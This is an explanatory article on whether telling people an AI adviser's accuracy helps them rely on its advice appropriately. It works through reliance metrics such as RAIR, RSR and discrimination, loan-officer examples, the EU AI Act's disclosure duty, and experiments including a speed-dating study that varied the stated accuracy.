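# Does telling people an AI's accuracy help them use its advice well, or only make them follow it more?

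## Accuracy disclosure and the measures of appropriate reliance

Accuracy disclosure means telling the people who use an AI system how often its outputs are correct. It matters most when the system advises and a person decides. For example, a loan officer may see a prediction that an applicant will repay, or a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis, and each can accept or overrule it. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people follow the advice if it is correct and keep their own answer if it is incorrect. An accuracy figure might help people do this, or it might only make them follow the system more or less often, regardless of whether the advice is correct.

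Stated accuracy is the share of correct outputs that users are told the system achieves overall. Developers measure it by running the trained system on test data, meaning examples with known answers that were not used in training. Observed accuracy is the share of correct outputs in the cases users actually work on, as far as they see it or are shown it. The two can differ widely. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built a classifier that labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 86% accuracy, then picked 16 reviews for their experiment so that its advice was right on exactly half. They gave participants no accuracy figure. If they had stated the 86%, it would have been true of the system overall but much too high for those 16 reviews.

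Vendors disclose accuracy because buyers ask for it, and in the European Union the law will soon require some of them to. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the current text of that part of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must include in the instructions for use "the level of accuracy, including its metrics", along with any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Providers owe this information to the deployer, usually the organisation that puts the system to use, and Article 13 does not specify whether the employee who receives the advice ever sees the number. The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone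 systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The stated aim of Article 13 is that deployers can interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, but whether an accuracy figure helps them do so is an empirical question.

### Answer, advice, revision

In most experiments on reliance, participants answer alone, see the AI's answer, then keep or change their own. Psychologists developed this design to study how people take advice from other people. In the hotel-review experiment, 200 participants from an online panel read each review as plain text, marked it as genuine or fake and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. Half of them also saw the words that had most influenced the verdict highlighted in the review. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct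 decision. They got no feedback on the 16 scored reviews, so they could not count the AI's errors.

When a participant's final answer matches correct advice, researchers need the participant's first answer, given before the advice, to tell whether the advice changed their mind or only confirmed it. For the same reason, Schemmer and colleagues exclude from their measures every case in which the first answer already matches the advice. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, the user in such a case may have relied on the AI or may just have agreed with it.

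Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues concede that people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it, and they suspect that this reduced switching in their own experiment. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that in many real settings nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI's recommendation arrives. The switching rates from these experiments are therefore more likely to underestimate everyday switching than to overestimate it. Comparisons between two groups are less affected, since both groups answered first.

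### Scoring ten decisions

Two common measures record only how much people follow the AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define them like this:

Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

Switch fraction = decisions that the user switched to the AI's answer ÷ decisions with initial disagreement

Neither takes any account of whether the advice was correct. For that, researchers speak of over-reliance, which is following incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues turned the distinction into a pair of ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

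RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ ÷ Σ CAᵢ

RSR = Σ CSRᵢ ÷ Σ IAᵢ

The sums run over all cases i. CAᵢ is 1 when the user was first wrong and the AI right, and CAIRᵢ is 1 when the user then switched to the AI's correct answer. IAᵢ is 1 when the user was first right and the AI wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 when the user then kept the right answer. All four are 0 otherwise. RAIR is therefore the share of useful corrections that the user accepts, and RSR is the share of harmful suggestions that the user rejects. A user who always made the right choice in these cases would score 1 on both.

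In a task with two possible answers, RAIR is the rate at which users switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and 1 − RSR is the rate at which they switch to incorrect advice when their first answer was right. Discrimination is the difference between these rates, RAIR − (1 − RSR). A user who switches at random scores about zero, however often they switch.

A made-up run of ten hotel reviews shows how the measures can give different results. The AI is right on seven reviews. The user's initial answer matches the AI's on five, and on four of those both are right. On three others the user is initially wrong and the AI is right, and on the last two the user is initially right and the AI is wrong. In one version of the run, the user gets no accuracy figure and switches once, to correct advice. In the other, the same user is first told that the AI is highly accurate and switches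 three times, twice to correct advice and once to incorrect advice.

| Measure | No figure | With figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Switch fraction | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Over-reliance (share of incorrect advice followed) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Under-reliance (share of correct advice rejected) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| RAIR | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
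| RSR | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Discrimination | 33 points | 17 points |
| Correct final decisions | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The agreement fraction rises by 20 points while RSR falls by half. A researcher who looked only at agreement would conclude that the disclosed accuracy figure made people use the AI more. Final accuracy is unchanged because the user gained one correct decision and lost another. The user became less discerning, but this shows only in the rows that separate correct from incorrect advice.

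RAIR and RSR can also mislead when read separately, as the real hotel-review data show. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without highlighted words, RSR was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice well. But RAIR in the same group was only 30%, so these participants also kept their own answer in 70% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They switched to correct advice about as often (30%) as to incorrect advice (28%), which suggests a general reluctance to switch more than an ability to tell good advice from bad. With highlighted words, the gap was wider (39% and 31%), though the rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

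Elsewhere the two ratios have moved in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who received explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR than those who received explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than those who received no explanation. The examples could therefore be called a success or a failure if only one of these results were reported.

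### Why trust ratings are no substitute

Asking people whether they trust the system would not measure reliance, though it would be much easier. Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, and each can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that taking the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice because they think it is mistaken. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice.

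In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how far they relied on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. In the hotel-review experiment, the highlighted words raised RAIR by nine points but left average trust unchanged at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. More trust was not clearly better either, since participants with higher trust had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, although both associations were weak. A rise in trust after an accuracy disclosure therefore suggests, at most, that people will follow the AI somewhat more, not that they will follow it at the right times.

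### What studies report

Researchers have not settled on a common set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Eight reported the agreement fraction, and seven or eight reported the switch fraction (the review's text and list differ by one). These counts probably make the field's measurement practices look better than they are, because the review excluded experiments that had measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

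Researchers may also define the same terms differently. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views of appropriate reliance and show how the same decision would be labelled under each. A user who is wrong at first, receives incorrect advice and stays wrong has over-relied under the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final answer. Schemmer and colleagues do not count this case at all, because the user and the AI agreed from the start. When a user is wrong at first and switches to correct advice, this is a success under two of the views. Under the third, which is about how far a technology dominates its users, it is "beneficial over-reliance".

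The formulas differ too. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right answers that users abandoned because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. In the ten-review run, that gives 0% and 20% instead of the table's 33% and 67%. Readers therefore need to check what each paper divides by before comparing over-reliance percentages. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases in which the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

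A single score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people follow correct advice more often or override incorrect advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counted a decision as appropriate if the participant followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. Explanations raised that score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI also did not measurably depend on whether the AI was right. The paper includes a warning against reading the higher score as a better ability to tell correct from incorrect advice.

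### Two answers

Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quantity of reliance, how often a person follows the AI, from its quality, how well the person chooses when to do so. Suppose an AI gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them correct. A person who follows seven of the ten has an agreement fraction of 70%, whichever seven they are. If they are the seven correct ones, every final decision is right, but if they are the three incorrect ones and four correct ones, only 40% of the final decisions are right.

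Final accuracy doesn't show why decisions improved, either. In another of their hypothetical cases, a person who cannot tell this AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice follows half of it and gets 50% of decisions right. After one change to the interface, the person follows only 30% of the advice, and all the advice they follow is correct. After a different change, the person follows 90% of the advice and is wrong to override the other 10%. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

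Disclosing an AI's accuracy might help people discriminate between correct and incorrect advice, or it might change only how much they rely on the AI. In the first case, a person who learns that an AI is wrong three times in ten might check each suggestion more carefully, catching more of its errors while still accepting its good corrections. RSR would then rise without an equal loss in RAIR. In the second case, a high figure would make people switch more often to both correct and incorrect advice, and a low figure would make them switch less often to both. RAIR and RSR would then move in opposite directions, and discrimination would not change.

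Disclosure could still be useful even if it only made people follow the AI's advice more. Schemmer and colleagues point out that when an AI's errors are random and nobody can spot them, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than oneself on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. A truthful accuracy figure tells people how accurate the AI is, but to apply this policy they also need a realistic idea of their own accuracy, which the figure doesn't provide.

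## What one accuracy figure can change in a hundred decisions

Suppose a loan officer's first judgement of whether an applicant will repay or default is right 70% of the time, and an AI's prediction is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the officer is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives the expected results for 100 applications.

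| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 56 | 14 |
| User wrong | 24 | 6 |

Because each decision has only two options, the user and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. That happens in 62 cases, and the advice can change the result only in the 38 where they disagree.

### Switching at a single rate

An overall accuracy figure is the same number for all 38 disagreements. A user with nothing else to go on can respond to it only by switching more often or less often. If they switch in a share s of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, they accept 24s useful corrections and give up 14s right answers:

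Final accuracy = 70 + 24s − 14s = 70 + 10s

The general version follows in one step. Let h be the user's accuracy alone and a the AI's. The cases where only the AI is right make up a minus the cases where both are right, and the cases where only the user is right make up h minus the same number. When one is subtracted from the other, the shared part cancels:

Final accuracy = h + s(a − h)

This user accepts a share s of useful corrections (RAIR) and rejects a share 1 − s of harmful suggestions (RSR), so discrimination is zero at every value of s.

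| Switch rate s | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions with an 80% accurate AI | 70 | 73 | 76 | 80 |
| Correct decisions with a 60% accurate AI | 70 | 67 | 64 | 60 |
| RAIR | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| RSR | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the officer learns that the AI is 80% accurate and raises s from 0.3 to 0.6, they accept on average 7.2 more corrections and lose 4.2 more right answers. Their accuracy rises from 73% to 76%, although they are no better at spotting errors, and their RSR falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

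With a 60% accurate AI, only the AI is right in 18 cases and only the user in 28, so switching to the AI's answer loses more correct decisions than it gains on average. An officer who learns the 60% figure and cuts s from 0.6 to 0.3 again gains three correct decisions. This time RSR rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and RAIR falls by the same amount, so the higher RSR doesn't show that the officer has become better at spotting bad advice, though it could easily be read that way.

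The formula can also be written as (1 − s)h + sa, a weighted average of the two accuracies. An average cannot exceed the larger of its parts, so a user who switches at one uniform rate never does better, in expectation, than the more accurate of the two alone. A truthful figure can at most lead such a user to always switch or never switch, whichever is more accurate, and this raises their expected accuracy by no more than the gap between h and a. If the AI and the user are equally accurate, the figure cannot improve the user's expected accuracy at all. Fok and Weld (2023) reach the same limit in *In Search of Verifiability*: people who use past performance alone to decide whether to defer cannot outperform both themselves and the AI.

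This holds only in expectation, because a person can beat the AI by luck over a short run. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten cases, a person who follows seven of its recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of beating it. With 100 cases and a 60% accurate AI, a person who follows 95 recommendations at random still has a chance of about 31%.

The formula holds whether or not the officer's and the AI's errors are independent, because the applications both get right cancel out however many there are. Independence does affect how much better judgement could add. In the table of 100 applications, an officer who always sided with whoever was right would get 94 correct. If the officer and the AI tended to fail on the same applications, the counts might instead be 65 both right, 15 only the AI, 5 only the officer and 15 neither. The accuracies would still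 be 70% and 80%, and uniform switching would still give 70 + 10s, but always siding with whoever was right would now give only 85.

### Adding the user's own confidence

Real users have more to go on than the figure. They are surer of some answers than of others, and this gives the best reply to anyone who thinks an overall number is useless in a single case. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, set out a rule from earlier research in which c is the user's confidence in their own answer and τ is a threshold:

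Final answer = the user's answer if c ≥ τ, and the AI's answer if c < τ

If the user's confidence is realistic and the AI is equally reliable on every kind of case, the best threshold is the AI's accuracy, which is the number disclosure gives the user.

Take a user who is right 90% of the time on half the cases and 50% on the rest, and who knows which half is which. The AI is right 80% of the time on both halves. If errors are independent within each half, the 38 disagreements split like this:

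| | Only the AI right | Only the user right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases where the user is confident | 4 | 9 |
| 50 cases where the user is unsure | 20 | 5 |

The totals are still 24 and 14, and the accuracies are still 70% and 80%. But the user can now keep their own answers on the confident half, which gives 45 correct decisions, and follow the AI on the unsure half, which gives 40. Together that is 85%, better than either the user or the AI alone. RAIR is 83% (20 of 24) and RSR is 64% (9 of 14), so discrimination is about 48 points. The user switched in 25 of the 38 disagreements, or 66%. Switching uniformly at that rate would have given 76.6%, so the other 8.4 points come entirely from switching at a higher rate when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

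The user needs the stated accuracy, as well as their own confidence, to know that the AI's 80% lies between their own 50% when guessing and 90% when confident. If the AI were 95% accurate throughout, they should follow it even when confident, and if it were 45% accurate, they should keep their own answer even when guessing.

The weak point is the assumption that the AI is equally reliable everywhere. The same user could face three different AIs, all of them truthfully described as 80% accurate:

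| AI accuracy where the user is confident / unsure | Hold when confident, follow when unsure | Always follow | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 85% | 80% | 83% | 64% |
| 100% / 60% | 75% | 80% | 75% | 0% |
| 60% / 100% | 95% | 80% | 89% | 100% |

In the second row, the same cases are hard for the AI and the user. The user therefore overrules the AI only on the half where it is always right, and follows it only on the half where it is often wrong. They keep none of their 10 right answers that the AI contradicts, and discrimination is minus 25 points, which is worse than switching at random. The AI is more accurate than the user on both halves, so the user should always follow it. In the third row, their strengths are complementary and the rule does very well. In general, users do better to keep their own answers on the confident half as long as the AI is less than 90% accurate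 there, and they can't tell whether it is from an overall figure of 80%.

The same case can be hard for both the person and the AI. A blurred scan is hard for a doctor and a classifier alike, and a thin credit file leaves both a loan officer and a model with little information. A single average accuracy figure can't show which cases these are, though the AI's confidence score for a particular case might.

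People do seem to use their own confidence in roughly this way. In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solving visual reasoning puzzles rated their confidence in their first answer from one to five. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they gave a one and 35.9% of the time when they gave a five.

Takayanagi and colleagues also varied the stated accuracy. Their 121 participants read short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI prediction, randomly described as 51% or 80% accurate, and could revise their answer. The table gives the share of disagreements in which participants switched. "Confident" means above the sample's median confidence.

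| | Told 51% | Told 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Confident decisions | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Unsure decisions | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| All decisions | 26.9% | 36.3% |

The higher figure raised switching by 14 percentage points when participants were confident, but by only five when they were unsure, and the latter difference was not significant. This fits the threshold rule poorly. Participants who heard that the AI was 80% accurate still kept their own answer in 55% of the disagreements where they were unsure. Those who heard 51% switched in 40% of such disagreements, though this would do little harm if they were guessing anyway. The comparison with the rule is rough, because participants recorded their confidence on a slider that wasn't tied to probabilities, and "unsure" covers half of all their decisions.

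In the loan example, every ten points of uniform switching adds one correct decision in 100, so the overall shift of 9.4 points would add slightly less than one.

The rule also works only if users' confidence is realistic. Someone who feels 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time will overrule an 80% accurate AI when they should defer to it. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked participants to predict people's incomes and found more errors where participants' confidence did not match their correctness. They then tested three exercises to correct confidence, without any AI involved, and two worked. One asked participants to think about why the opposite answer might be right, which they found mentally demanding. The other gave them feedback on how their confidence compared with their results.

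In their last experiment, Ma and colleagues tested how such training affects decisions made with AI advice. People rejected correct advice less often and performed better, but they followed incorrect advice as often as before. More realistic confidence therefore reduced only one of the two errors, though the 85% example might lead one to expect it to reduce both.

### How much people follow, and how well they choose

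The user who switched in 66% of disagreements could have ended up with 85% or 76.6% accuracy. Both outcomes involve the same quantity of reliance but differ in its quality. Schoeffer and colleagues measure quantity as the fraction of decisions that agree with the AI, because people in their setting don't answer before seeing its advice. They derive the range of possible accuracy for each quantity. The idea appeared earlier in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022).

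For an 80% accurate AI, the range looks like this:

| Share of advice followed | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 95% | 75% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

A person who follows half the advice cannot match this AI, however well they choose, because they must overrule at least 30 correct recommendations in 100. To beat it, they need to follow more than 60% of its advice. For an AI with accuracy a, the threshold is 2a − 100%, so it rises to 80% when the AI is 90% accurate. A truthful high accuracy figure could therefore help even someone who is good at judging which advice to follow, if it stopped them from overruling the AI too often to beat it.

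The range of possible accuracy narrows as people follow more of the advice, until someone who follows all of it matches the AI's accuracy. Someone who follows 95% of it can score at most five points above or below the AI, depending on which advice they reject.

Within the range, Schoeffer and colleagues also locate the person who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If A is the share of advice followed, that person's expected accuracy is:

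(100% − a) + (2a − 100%) × A

With an 80% accurate AI, people's decisions are 20% accurate if they overrule all of its advice and 80% accurate if they follow all of it. Following more of the advice blindly always raises accuracy, as long as the AI is better than a coin toss. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) therefore warns that a change to the system can improve decisions purely by making people follow it more.

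This line starts at 20%, whereas the loan officer's started at 70%, because Schoeffer and colleagues assume a person who has no opinion of their own and overrules the AI at random. Randomly reversing advice that is right 80% of the time mostly produces mistakes. The loan officer overrules the AI only when their own answer differs. Even an officer who never looks at the advice will match it in 62 of 100 cases and get 70 right, while the formula gives about 57 right for someone who follows 62% of the advice at random. People can therefore score above the line because they know something about the task, even if they didn't judge the advice well.

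Results on the line are easier to interpret. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their method to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan on different kinds of explanation. In one group, participants followed 85.9% of the advice from an AI that was about 67% accurate, and they got 61.5% of decisions right. Following the same share of advice at random would have given about 62.5%, so these participants showed no sign of knowing when to rely on the AI.

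Schoeffer and colleagues also condense quality into a single score, Q, which runs from 0 at the bottom of the possible range to 1 at the top. Q is not a fair way to compare groups that follow different amounts of advice. With a 70% accurate AI, a person who chooses at random scores 0.7 if they follow 30% of the advice and 0.3 if they follow 70%, though they show no judgement in either case. An accuracy figure that made people follow the AI more could therefore lower Q without making anyone less discerning. Discrimination doesn't have this problem because it stays at zero when people switch at random.

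### Judging a decision before or after the outcome

In the 85% example, the user abandoned five right answers on the unsure half, and RSR counts each as a failure. But the AI was right in 20 of the 25 disagreements in that half, and the user couldn't tell which 20, so switching was the best choice available all 25 times.

Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance for this reason. They call it outcome-graded, because it depends on whether the advice later proves correct. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts repayment for both, but only one borrower repays. Under the outcome-graded definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded definition, under which reliance is appropriate if people follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would,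 and use their own judgment otherwise. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time and unsure about a decision acts appropriately by following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

Raees and Papangelis disagree. They think people who accept all of a highly accurate system's advice may perform better but are merely complying with it, which is not appropriate reliance.

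Whether disclosure leads to over-reliance depends on how over-reliance is defined. Suppose the original loan officer, who doesn't know which cases the AI gets wrong, learns that it is 80% accurate and begins to follow it every time. The officer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and RSR falls to zero. This is severe over-reliance by the outcome-graded definition, but the right response by the strategy-graded one. The second judgement of the officer is more convincing, because they could not have done better with what they knew. But researchers still need to look at outcomes to find out whether people can tell good advice from bad.

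In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection in mathematical form, pointing out that the usual definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. In the loan example, an officer who switches to the AI's answer in 90% of disagreements gets 79 decisions right, one fewer than the AI alone, so they should follow it more. But of their 21 errors, 12.6 on average are right answers they gave up and only 2.4 are corrections they refused. In the other six, the officer and the AI were both wrong from the start. Anyone who sorts the errors by type will conclude that the officer follows the AI too much.

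Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They measure reliance by the switch fraction, so over-reliance means switching more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-reliance means switching less often. Schoeffer and colleagues instead say that people over-rely when they follow a larger share of advice than the AI's accuracy. An officer who switches uniformly at 0.6 agrees with the 80% accurate AI in about 85% of cases, and so over-relies by this second standard. But if the officer knows nothing that distinguishes one case from another, they under-rely by Guo and colleagues' standard, because the ideal decision-maker would switch every time.

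The framework also splits a person's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is what they lose by switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is what they lose by switching in the wrong cases. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score anyone could achieve while switching at the person's actual rate. The example with a confident and an unsure half shows how this works for a user who ignores their own confidence and switches uniformly:

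| Switch rate | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Best possible at this switch rate | 76.8% | 83.7% |
| Actual accuracy | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Reliance loss (points) | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Discrimination loss (points) | 3.8 | 7.7 |

The middle figures assume that all switches happen on the unsure half, where each switch adds 0.6 correct decisions on average. If disclosure raises the rate from 0.3 to 0.6, it removes most of the reliance loss. Discrimination loss doubles, even though the user is no worse at choosing, because they now make twice as many switches regardless of the case. Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the gap between the best possible accuracy and that of the better party alone, which is five points here.

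Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered law-school admission questions with an AI whose accuracy the researchers had set close to the participants' own. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people followed the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people switched more often than was ideal, but almost all of their loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Under the formula for uniform switching, the switching rate could hardly matter because a − h was close to zero. Telling these participants the AI's overall accuracy would probably have helped little unless it also changed where they switched.

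An older experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) offers more support for disclosing accuracy. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was much better at this than they were. Those who saw the AI's verdict with its accuracy performed better than those who saw the verdict with a heatmap, which shaded the words in the review by their influence on the verdict. Guo and colleagues found similar reliance loss in the two groups but smaller discrimination loss with the accuracy figure. They conclude that the figure helped people tell when the AI was the better judge.

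Uniform switching would produce the opposite result. The participants' own confidence could explain this one, as in the 85% example. But the comparison is between two displays, so the difference may have arisen because the heatmaps misled people, not because the figure helped them. Guo and colleagues offer their explanation only as a presumption.

Guo and colleagues' method has another difficulty with material like hotel reviews. How well an ideal decision-maker would do depends on how much the evidence in each case reveals, which is hard to estimate when no two reviews are alike. For their main results, they treat the observed outcomes as if a perfect reader could have inferred them from the text. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on what is achievable. Because it relies on hindsight, discrimination loss may also include mistakes that nobody could have foreseen. They repeated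 the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids this assumption, and report that their conclusions held.

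## Speed-dating predictions: identical advice under different accuracy claims

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) isolated the effect of an accuracy figure by changing the figure while keeping the advice the same. They recruited 1,994 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read a short profile of one person from each of forty real speed dates, including what that person valued in a partner and how they had rated their date. They predicted whether the person wanted to see their date again, saw a machine-learning model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer.

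The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. In four, the instructions gave the model's accuracy on a large set of other speed daters as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and a reminder appeared with every prediction. The fifth gave no figure. Everyone saw the same forty dates and the same forty predictions, 32 of which were correct. Only the stated accuracy differed between the groups, so if people given the 95% figure followed the model more often than people given the 60% figure, the figure must have caused the difference.

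### Four true figures for the same advice

The stated accuracy figures were all true. Yin and colleagues built four models of different types and tested each on 500 speed daters whose decisions the researchers already knew. The models scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95%, but all four made the same predictions for the forty dates in the experiment.

Models with very different scores can still agree on many cases. On 500 people, these four made 200, 150, 50 and 25 errors. Even if no two models were wrong about the same person, the errors would cover only 425 people, so all four models were right about at least 75. They could all be wrong about at most 25 people, the number the best model got wrong, but the experiment needed only eight such cases.

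Each figure was therefore true of its model in general, but for these forty cases the 60% figure was 20 points too low and the 95% figure 15 points too high. Participants couldn't directly notice this in the first half, because they got no feedback on individual predictions. After twenty dates, a screen showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's, which the researchers had arranged to be 80% (16 of 20). They then predicted the other twenty.

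### Before the feedback screen

Yin and colleagues measured the agreement fraction and the switch fraction in each half, and at the end they asked participants how much they had trusted the model in each. They describe all three as measures of trust, though the first two measure reliance. In the first half, participants followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was high.

To express the size of the effect, the researchers used eta squared (η²), which is the share of all the variation between participants that the difference between groups accounts for:

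η² = Σ n_g (x̄_g − x̄)² ÷ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is one participant's switch fraction, x̄ is the average over all participants, x̄_g is the average in group g, and n_g is the number of people in that group. η² would be 0 if every group had the same average, and 1 if the groups differed but everyone within a group had the same switch fraction.

| η² for stated accuracy | Before feedback | After feedback |
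|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Before feedback, the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching. With this many participants, an effect of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻²⁴), but the group averages varied only about a quarter as much as individuals within a group.

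Yin and colleagues report the effect as eta squared and show the group averages only in charts, so a later experiment gives a better idea of its size in percentage points. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, had 1,224 people do the same speed-dating task with a confidence score added beside each prediction. In the groups whose model was right on 55% of the first twenty dates, stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the agreement fraction by 2.9 points and the switch fraction by 5.5. The effect on agreement was about half the effect on switching because people's first answers already matched the model's in roughly half the cases.

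People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people who were told 60%, 70% or nothing. Within each of these two clusters, people behaved much alike, so the response to the figures was not gradual. Yin and colleagues compared every pair of groups on two measures using Tukey's test, which allows for the number of comparisons. They had also varied payment, so there were ten groups and 90 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 37 of the 48 comparisons between clusters, but in only two of the 42 within a cluster.

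This is odd, because only about one in nine people in the 70% group did better than 70% on their own, judging by the accuracies that Yin and colleagues report. The rest would have done at least as well, on average, by always following a model of that accuracy. Yet the group followed the model about as often as people who weren't told its accuracy. Perhaps many participants thought they were right more than 70% of the time, in which case only the 90% and 95% figures would have impressed them. Nobody asked them how accurate they thought they were, so this is a guess.

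The match between "no figure" and "60%" may also depend on the task. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment (*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, 2018), people followed the AI more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%, than when they saw none. The question had two possible answers, so an accuracy of 50% was no better than a coin toss and gave people no good reason to follow the AI more. When the researchers also stated the 50% as a frequency, the effect almost disappeared. Some participants may have taken the presence of a statistic as a sign of quality.

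### Paying for correct answers

Participants in online experiments may click through without thinking, so Yin and colleagues offered half the groups a bonus for accuracy. Everyone received $1.50, and the bonus groups earned 10 cents for each correct final prediction, up to a $4 bonus. The bonus had no significant effect on agreement (p = 0.30) or switching (p = 0.11) in the first half of the experiment, or on either measure in the second half. It also didn't alter the effect of the stated accuracy.

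The result makes it less likely that the accuracy figure mattered only because people had no reason to care. The bonus may still have helped, because people who thought harder about each date might have followed the model just as often but chosen better when to follow it, and neither measure would have captured that. Yin and colleagues also warn that the result could differ when the stakes are much higher, as in a doctor's life-or-death decisions.

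### After the feedback screen

The stated accuracy mattered much less after participants saw the feedback screen. Its effect size (η²) fell to about a fifth of its earlier value for agreement and to under a quarter for switching. No two groups still differed significantly in agreement. Five pairs of groups still differed significantly in switching, and four of those paired a 60% group with a 90% or 95% group.

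The groups converged mainly because people who had been told a low accuracy figure, or none, began to follow the model more. Agreement with the model rose in all ten groups, even among people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had been right only 80% of the time. If participants had been comparing the model's results with its advertised accuracy, those people should have followed it less.

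Yin and colleagues think that participants compared the model with themselves instead. Only 68 people, 3.4% of the total, had matched or beaten the model in the first half, so almost everyone saw on the screen that the model had done better than they had. The most informative cases are people whose own accuracy was above the stated figure but below the observed 80%. Among the 146 such people in the two 60% groups, the switch fraction rose by 15 points in one group and 11 in the other.

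People who are told only an AI's accuracy still have to guess their own, and the feedback screen removed that guesswork. But every participant saw the screen, so some of the rise may have come from practice or fatigue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers separate evidence that feedback matters. Without feedback, people's reliance on an AI adviser did not vary with its quality at all, although they could still tell that a helpful assistant had said fewer incorrect things than an unhelpful one.

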